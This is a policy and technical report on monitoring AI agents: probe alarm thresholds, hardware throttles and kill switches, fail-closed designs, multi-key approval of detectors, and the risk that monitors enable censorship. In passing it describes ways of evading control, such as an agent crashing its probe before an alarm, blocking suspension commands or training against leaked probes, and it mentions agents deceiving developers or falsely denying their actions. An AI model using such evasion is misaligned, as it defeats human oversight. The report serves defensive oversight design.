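In their simulations, even a perfect detector that caught every failure immediately could raise false alarms on only 2.0% to 3.3% of good runs before acting on its alarms stopped being worthwhile. Real monitors did better on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons with never intervening showed that acting on the alarms was better. A failed run in these simulations mostly wasted time, though, and sabotage could do far more harm.

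In the earlier example of a company with a million daily tasks, the probe raises seven correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, or about 143 false alarms for each correct one. By the formula, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if acting on a correct one prevents more than about 143 times as much harm as acting on a false one causes.

If a brief hold costs $1, a correct alarm has to prevent at least $143 of harm on average, which seems easy to justify for an agent that can change a company's code. The threshold rises to about $3,600 if pausing a task for review costs $25, and to about $1.4 million if stopping a server costs $10,000. These costs are invented. Gao didn't measure the cost of false reviews or blocks, so an operator would have to estimate them from its own work.

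### Slowing the chip

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani of Princeton University proposed four controls that slow an AI chip while it runs. The controls are in the chip's circuits and have no software interface, so Ma and Forzani assume that they can't be altered by the AI agent, which the two treat as an insider, or by a human attacker with physical access to the chip.

Three of the four controls restrict the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip, and the fourth restricts the smaller memories inside each processing core. The table shows how much performance fell with one-eighth of the usual resource, or eight times the usual delay.

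| Control | Loss when reading a prompt | Loss when writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer wait for the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Fewer replies from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to core memory | 63% | 17% |

An agent both reads and writes, so an effective throttle would probably need to combine controls, such as less cache and a longer wait. The controls had much less effect on most of the six other kinds of program the team tested, but switching off processing cores slowed nearly everything.

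Each control changes setting in one clock cycle. When the chip was reading a prompt, its speed then took about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles to settle, depending on the control. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the stated clock speed of 1,410 MHz they take about 57 microseconds. Either delay is short enough for responding to an alarm.

All these results come from a simulation of NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. Nobody has built the controls into a chip. Ma and Forzani expect them to work on newer designs, but the size of the effects could change.

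Cutting a chip's speed by 80% makes the same work take five times as long. An attack that would have taken ten hours takes 50, giving investigators more time to stop it. But slowing the chip is a poor defence against a single destructive action. If an agent normally writes 50 tokens a second, a 20-token command to delete a database takes two seconds instead of 0.4.

It also affects too many people to be a good first response. If the GPU is serving 64 users at once, a false alarm about one user's agent slows the work of the other 63.

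Ma and Forzani leave detection to others but suggest a classifier on the chip as one possible trigger. This would keep the whole process in hardware but depends on progress in interpretability. The alternative is a cryptographically authenticated message from a trusted authority, which an attacker could try to block. An enclave running a probe could perhaps send that message, but someone would first have to design the connection.

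### Switching the chip off

Forzani's undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (April 2026), describes a circuit that receives such a message. The circuit can disable or slow a GPU when a trusted outside monitor sends a 64-byte command. It checks the command with a secret key and a counter, so an attacker can't forge a command without the key or replay an old one.

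Checking a command takes about 1,376 cycles, or roughly a microsecond at the A100's speed. The circuit would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. Forzani tested the circuit in a detailed hardware description of two small GPU designs, which is closer to a working chip than a paper proposal but is not a test on a physical chip.

The switch works only if the command reaches it. Forzani tried disguising commands as ordinary text, but found that the sentences were detectable and that decoding them looked different from the model's normal work. An adversary who controlled the connection might therefore recognise the commands and block them.

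*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the opposite arrangement, in which a chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or data routing. A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each operation subtracts one, and the block stops working when the allowance runs out.

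Every licence has to match a fresh nonce from its block. An attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

Waiting for a licence to expire is a slow response to an alarm. If each licence lasts three days and the alarm comes just after a renewal, the chip can run for almost three more days. Because the allowance counts operations, slowing the chip to a fifth of its speed could stretch that to 15 days. It would work best to combine a direct command to stop the chip after an alarm with an expiring licence in case the command can't get through.

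Petrie's off-switch is only a design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes hardware-embedded enforcement as largely theoretical, and notes the problem of a single party having the power to disable chips. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, which would also help if someone stole one party's key. If someone destroyed all the keys, the chips would stop permanently, so the parties would need secure backups in several places.

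### Whether work should stop when the monitor falls silent

Engineers call a system "fail-closed" if it stops when its monitor fails and "fail-open" if it continues. The choice determines whether the model may keep running once heartbeats stop arriving.

The argument for stopping the model when the monitor goes silent is that an attacker could otherwise easily get around the monitor. An agent that expected to set off an alarm could crash the probe first, and an operator could unplug the network. If the model stops in both cases, neither tactic yields any unmonitored work. The rule also gives the operator a strong reason to keep the monitor reliable.

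Governments may face the same choice. Barnett writes that if states don't trust each other's monitoring, they could power off their chips as a last resort and let rival inspectors confirm it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise proposes shutting down hardware that nobody can verify and checking continuously that it stays off. Both proposals would give up the benefits of running AI on that hardware.

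The argument for letting the model keep running when the monitor goes silent is that most silences will probably be ordinary faults. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. If a hospital uses the model to sort emergency calls, people could die if it stopped for those hours. A fail-closed system also lets anyone who can cut the connection shut down the service, and a flaw in the stopping mechanism could shut it down by accident.

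A malicious user might trigger false alarms on purpose, either by sending requests that look like an attack or by planting suspicious text where other people's agents will read it. If every alarm stops a server, one user can interrupt everyone on it. An operator that wants a higher alarm threshold might also welcome many false alarms, because they make the monitor look unreliable. Responses should therefore affect only the flagged task until someone confirms that the problem is wider.

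A grace period can prevent short faults from stopping useful work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and delivering new ones by satellite link or hand-carried storage device in an emergency. But several days is a long time to leave a dangerous agent unmonitored. An attacker could also cause repeated outages, each just shorter than the grace period, so the authoriser should renew a licence only after receiving all the missing records.

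When the monitor stops reporting, it seems best to stop different kinds of work at different times. Agents with broad access to a company's systems should immediately lose the ability to take actions they can't undo. Ordinary chat could continue for a short, fixed period.

A hospital should have a second monitor on separate equipment and a procedure for working without the model. If two monitors each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. A shared power supply or software fault would make that time much longer.

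### A policy for today's probes

The table sets out a possible policy for the company with a million daily tasks. The time limits are starting points.

| Signal | Response | Who can lift it | Can present evidence justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score below the alarm threshold | Record the score | Nobody needs to | Yes |
| One call above the threshold | Hold its output for an automated second check | The second check | Yes, for tested tasks where a short delay is harmless |
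| Second check agrees | Pause the run, limit the agent to reading files and call a reviewer | The reviewer | Yes, for agents that could do serious damage |
| One very high score, unconfirmed | End the run automatically | Senior staff | No |
| Reviewer confirms the harm | End the run and withdraw the agent's credentials | Senior staff | Yes, because a person has examined the evidence |
| Reviewers confirm related harm in several runs | Slow or stop the affected machines | Two of three independent key holders | Only with that confirmation |
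| No heartbeat for three minutes | Block actions that nobody can undo | The witnesses, once all missing records arrive | Yes, because it doesn't depend on the probe's accuracy |
| No heartbeat for an hour | Stop, except for listed safety-critical services with a backup monitor | Two of three independent key holders | Yes, if the operator has tested the backup |

In the example, the probe holds about 1,007 tasks a day. If each check takes half a second, the holds add less than nine minutes of delay a day across the company.

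The amount of human review depends on how well the second check performs. If it performed as well as GPT-4.1-mini did on StepShield's small test set, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would pass on about 56 false alarms and between six and seven real ones a day, which would take about 16 hours to review. Pausing a run after each of these alarms would be worthwhile if the benefit of a correct alarm were more than about eight times the harm of a false one. With the results from the larger test set, reviewers would receive about 364 false alarms and four real ones a day, which would take 92 hours to review. An operator should therefore measure the second check on its own tasks before letting it pause runs.

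A probe score alone doesn't yet justify ending a run. Even with Raghav's strict threshold, the probe flagged 2 of the 51 runs in which the agent refused to leak the secret. Those agents were under pressure from another agent, so ordinary work might set off fewer false alarms. But if the rate were the same, the company would wrongly end about 39,000 tasks a day.

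## Deciding who approves the detectors that are loaded

If an alarm can pause an agent or stop a machine, whoever approves the detector decides what agents and their users are not allowed to do. A developer that approved its own detector could pick one that rarely raises an alarm, and a government with sole power of approval could load one that detects dissent.

Nobody appears to have published an approval process for activation detectors. The closest plans concern rules for AI chips, and they leave open who sets those rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes chips whose rules could come from a range of parties, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

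### From proposal to retirement

Suppose an auditor proposes a detector package that catches coding agents falsely denying what they did. In the proposal, the auditor specifies this behavior, the models and tasks the package covers, the training data, and what an alarm may trigger. The developer has to cooperate from the start, because the auditor can't train a probe without the model's activations.

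A separate team tests the package on those models. If it passes, the key-holders sign its hash together with the hashes of the models it covers. The operator then loads the package. The enclave checks the signatures and runs only models whose hashes are on the signed list.

| Power | Who could hold it | The main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a package | Developer, auditor or regulator | A developer may propose a weak detector |
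| Test it | An auditor with no part in building it | The auditor may want the developer's repeat business |
| Sign it | Three of five key-holders | Holders may share an interest or a paymaster |
| Load it | Operator, with the enclave checking signatures | The operator may delay a stricter package |
| Retest it after a model update | Enclave for stored tests, auditor for new ones | Small losses may add up over many updates |
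| Suspend it in an emergency | Any two holders other than the developer | Suspension may become a way to switch off the monitor |
| Retire it | Three of five key-holders | Old alarms may become impossible to recheck |

Because model updates often make probes unreliable, approval has to lapse whenever the model's hash changes. But a developer that updates its model every week can't wait a month for each new approval. The key-holders could agree in advance that a package stays valid for two more weeks if it passes the stored tests inside the enclave, while the auditor collects new examples.

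Each retest should compare the package with its original results, not just those from the previous update. If each update could lower the detection rate by up to ten percentage points, a package that started at 90% and lost nine points each time would pass three retests and end at 63%.

In an emergency, such as a leak of the probe's weights or a probe that starts flagging a tenth of all harmless tasks, two holders could suspend the package immediately. The enclave would return to the previous package if that one covers the current model. If no earlier package covers it, the rules for a silent monitor should apply. Otherwise, suspending the package would be the easiest way to run a model unmonitored.

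An operator that had learned to evade a leaked probe might block the message suspending its approval, so approvals, like chip licences, should expire unless the key-holders renew them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a chip could stop working unless it installs an update about every three months. Three months is a long time to rely on a leaked probe, but with weekly renewal the probe could run for at most a week after its last renewal.

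The key-holders can retire the package once none of the listed models are in use. The auditor should keep a copy so that people can still investigate old alarms. The auditor could also publish the weights, unless the next package is so similar that publication would help a developer train against it.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five parties each hold one signing key: the developer, the chip's vendor, an independent auditor, a regulator, and a joint body of universities and civil-liberties groups. The enclave's measured software contains the five matching public keys and loads a detector package only if at least three of them have signed it. Separate signatures are better than one key split into shares because they show who approved each package.

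If each holder signs with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least three sign is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of signing a harmful package and a 90% chance of signing a sound one on time.

| Signatures needed | Harmful package approved | Sound package approved on time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% |
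| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59.0% |

Three signatures are a reasonable compromise under these assumptions, but real holders aren't independent. The developer may pay the auditor, and a government may pressure both the regulator and the vendor. If two of the five holders always act together, the chance of approving a harmful package rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. The choice of holders therefore matters as much as the number of signatures. One safeguard would be to require that at least one signature come from the regulator or the joint body, so that the developer, vendor and auditor can't approve a package alone.

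The vendor has the weakest case for holding one of the approval keys, because it can already forge attestations with its root keys and has no special knowledge of deception. It might be better to give its key to a regulator from another country.

If the developer and the vendor refuse to sign the detector package for false denials because they expect too many false alarms, the auditor, the regulator and the joint body can still approve it. The log should record both refusals and the reasons for them, and the auditor can test the objection with a silent trial on live work.

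If the auditor and the joint body refuse, perhaps because the test set was too small, the other three can also approve the package. This is more worrying, because those with the least to gain from approval have objected to the evidence. If the auditor refuses, another testing team should carry out a second review before the package can load.

If a thief stole the vendor's key, that one signature wouldn't be enough to load anything, and an unexpected signature in the public log would alert the other holders. The holders would suspend the key, and any three of the remaining four could still approve packages. They would also have to recheck every package that had exactly three signatures, including the vendor's, because the key might have been stolen before anyone noticed.

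If two holders refuse a package while the vendor's key is suspended, only two of the three required signatures are available, so no new package can load and the existing one stays in use until it expires. This delay is acceptable if the new package is a routine improvement but dangerous if the existing one is faulty, so each holder should have a replacement key ready. Installing a replacement key also needs three signatures, because otherwise a thief could install one before the holder does.

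### Letting affected people vote

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which the people an AI agent affects decide whether its computing licence continues. Supporters and objectors contribute a special currency. The scheme calculates each side's strength by adding the square roots of its individual contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who contribute 4 each have a strength of (5 × 2)² = 100. One objector who contributes 36 has a strength of only 36, despite contributing more than the supporters' combined 20.

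A certified safety limit overrides any amount of support. Chandra and colleagues exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they name an agent's ability to manipulate its own voters as the main unsolved problem. The scheme therefore can't be used for sabotage detectors, because a persuasive agent could campaign against the detector that monitors it. The scheme might suit a detector for an ordinary content rule in a cooperative or a city service, where members disagree about the rule and can reverse a bad decision.

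### Secret weights and public scrutiny

Keeping a detector's weights secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to evade it, but publishing them lets any researcher look for mistakes, such as false alarms on one dialect or one kind of legal work. If an alarm stops a product launch, the developer will also want to examine the detector that raised it.

Much of the system can be public in either case. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argues that developers of verification hardware should work in the open so that independent experts can check for hidden weaknesses and back doors. The same argument applies to the code that loads the probe, checks the signatures and writes the log. Publishing this code would not make it less secure, so only the weights and the test examples need to be kept secret.

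A linear probe is hard to keep secret, though, because an operator who could compare the probe's scores with its own model's activations could work out the weights. To prevent this, the enclave would have to encrypt the scores for the auditor and show the operator only the final decision.

A sealed test set prevents the developer from training on the test examples. The auditor publishes a hash of the set before testing, so that nobody can swap the examples later, and releases them once the package is retired. The developer can still keep submitting packages until one passes. If a poor package has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 such packages will pass. The auditor should limit the number of attempts and replace some examples after each one.

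Testing inside an enclave, as in *Attestable Audits*, can protect the developer's model, the auditor's tests and the proposer's probe at the same time. In the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar arrangement as double-blind, because evaluators can't access the model's parameters and developers can't know which evaluations the evaluators run. They say that secure auditing infrastructure is possible but that engineers still have to build and integrate it. They also say that experts haven't settled how much access each kind of test needs.

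A double-blind test can't rule out a hidden purpose in a secret probe, because the auditor sees results only for examples somebody thought to include. At least two examiners from different organisations should therefore inspect the full weights and the training data under confidentiality rules. This seems the best compromise while a probe is in use, provided it is published once it is no longer in use.

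### Whether readable rules are easier to certify

Even with full access, an examiner can't tell what a probe detects by reading its thousands of weights. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) makes part of the detector readable. A trained classifier recognises 23 "cognitive elements" in a model's activations, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. Written rules combine these elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for tax scams, for example, is "threaten AND taxation".

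To train the classifier, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short examples of each element and used 300 per element. The monitored model revised each example while "thinking about" the element, and the researchers recorded the outputs of its attention layers. The classifier, a small neural network, learned to recognise the elements from these activations, five tokens at a time. A rule fires once all the elements the rule requires have appeared in the conversation, even if they were far apart.

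An operator can also give each rule a score. For a rule that joins k elements with AND, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k).

If "threaten" and "taxation" both have a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the probability of "threaten" falls to 0.01, the score falls to about 0.09, so one strong element can't make up for a missing one.

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. Each test included 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The table compares GAVEL on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with an activation classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse.

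| | GAVEL | Classifier trained on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Average false alarm rate per conversation | Under 1% | 7% |
| Highest false alarm rate for one kind of misuse | 2% | 35% |

GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model took per token. It also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training examples were in English. When the researchers mixed harmless chatter into harmful conversations, GAVEL still caught more than 85% of them in every category, while GPT-4, which read the text, caught only 12% of those that encouraged delusions.

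GAVEL did less well on general conversations, flagging 0.8% of harmless ones in one collection and 8.8% in another. At the higher rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would have 88,000 false alarms daily. In a separate comparison in the paper, this type of detector had false alarm rates of 14% for online-shopping scams and 9% for racist content, although both rates round to zero in the main results. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the misuse tests, which probably made the tests easier. None of the nine categories covers an agent that sabotages its operator's work.

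Readable rules do help a reviewer find problems that nobody could find by reading a probe's weights. For example, GAVEL's phishing rule fires when the model creates content and either tells someone to click, tells someone to provide something, or discusses personal information. A reviewer can see at once that the rule might flag a company's privacy notice. A careful reviewer would also notice that the plain-English version says "grant" where the formal version uses the element for "provide".

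But "personal information" still means whatever the classifier learned from its 300 examples, so the auditor has to test each element as well as each rule. Errors also accumulate, so a rule that needs three elements catches only 86% of cases if the classifier independently detects each one 95% of the time. In a long agent task, unrelated elements may appear hours apart and set off a rule by accident.

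Rules are therefore easier to review and correct than a trained vector, but their detection rates are no easier to certify. They suit misuse that people can break down into visible parts. For detecting false denials, much better evidence supports the probes in *Telling FIBS*, and nobody appears to have tested a set of elements that could replace them.

### Surveillance and censorship through the same channel

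GAVEL's rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which also covers a voter drafting a letter about a candidate. A government that could sign such a rule could block campaign material or collect the names of the people who wrote it. GAVEL can combine existing elements without retraining, so adding such a rule might take one line.

A secret probe could do the same less visibly. Its signers might call it a detector for dangerous persuasion even though most of its training examples came from one party's supporters. The enclave would still attest that the approved package ran correctly, and the log would serve as a reliable list of dissidents.

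*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that global control over computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Its main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule, which would make it hard for one state to pursue its own political goals. This protects states from one another better than it protects their citizens, because governments that otherwise disagree might still agree to suppress the same kinds of speech. Determined states can already conduct comprehensive surveillance, as the paper points out, but a ready-made monitor in every data centre would make it cheaper.

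The strongest limit would be to build a short list of permitted purposes into the enclave's measured software, such as detecting sabotage, false denials by agents and help with named weapons. The enclave would reject a package with any other stated purpose. Adding a purpose could require four signatures and a public notice period, and every customer could see from the new measurement that the list had changed.

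A detector's stated purpose can still be false, so the software could also ban rules based only on a topic by requiring every rule to include a harmful behaviour or an instruction to a person. GAVEL's tax scam rule would pass because it includes a threat. Its election rule would fail, and so would its rule for SQL injection, an attack on databases, which combines writing a database query with faulty syntax. The ban would block some legitimate detectors unless the key-holders approved exceptions.

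Trained probes need a different check. The auditor can run them on lawful political speech from many parties and countries. By the earlier formula, 2,995 independent conversations without an alarm would give 95% confidence that the false alarm rate on such speech is below 0.1%. This test would expose a probe that reacted to politics in general, but it would probably miss one trained to recognise a single journalist's name. Examiners have to inspect the training data to find a probe that narrow.

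The system should also limit what an alarm reveals. Detectors that monitor an agent's actions don't need the user's identity. Detectors that monitor users' requests are more dangerous, so they should require the joint body's signature and a separate log that the police can open only with a court order. A public register could list each loaded package with its purpose, signers and hash.

None of this would stop a government that controls all the local key-holders, since it could order companies to run different software. Foreign customers would see the new measurement and could leave, but citizens might have no alternative.

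### What the law requires in October 2026

No law or pledge described here explicitly requires an activation monitor or gives one special legal status. The closest is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than similar laws in California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

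The text that the Illinois Senate passed applies those duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer has to follow its own framework, which must explain how it manages risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer would have to run an approved probe on every internal agent only if it had promised to in its framework. The auditor would then have to check that it did, and signed records would make the check much easier.

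The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and forbidding copies. The audit provisions don't say how an auditor could keep a probe's weights secret from the developer.

Illinois also requires developers to report within 72 hours when they have good reason to believe that a model has deceived them to subvert their controls or monitoring. The rule applies only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One unconfirmed alarm would rarely be enough, since only one in 144 alarms was real in the earlier example. An alarm confirmed by a reviewer might start the 72 hours.

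According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a California law requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers. They must avoid financial conflicts and can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. A second law, enacted on the same day in September according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), concerns independent verification organisations. Senator McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary scheme for assessing AI systems, in effect from 1 January. Such an organisation could plausibly test detector packages, but developers wouldn't have to use it.

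The EU AI Act gives a regulator more direct powers. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It could perhaps ask for a monitor under this article, but the Act doesn't specify one or who would approve its detectors.

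The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nvidia, which makes confidential GPUs, signed it along with several developers that could run probes on them. The signatories could agree on a common format for detector packages, but the reported terms don't require it.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such an evaluator could run sealed tests, check which package the operator had loaded and hold one of the five keys. None of these powers is in the reported pledges, so the companies and their evaluators would have to agree on them.
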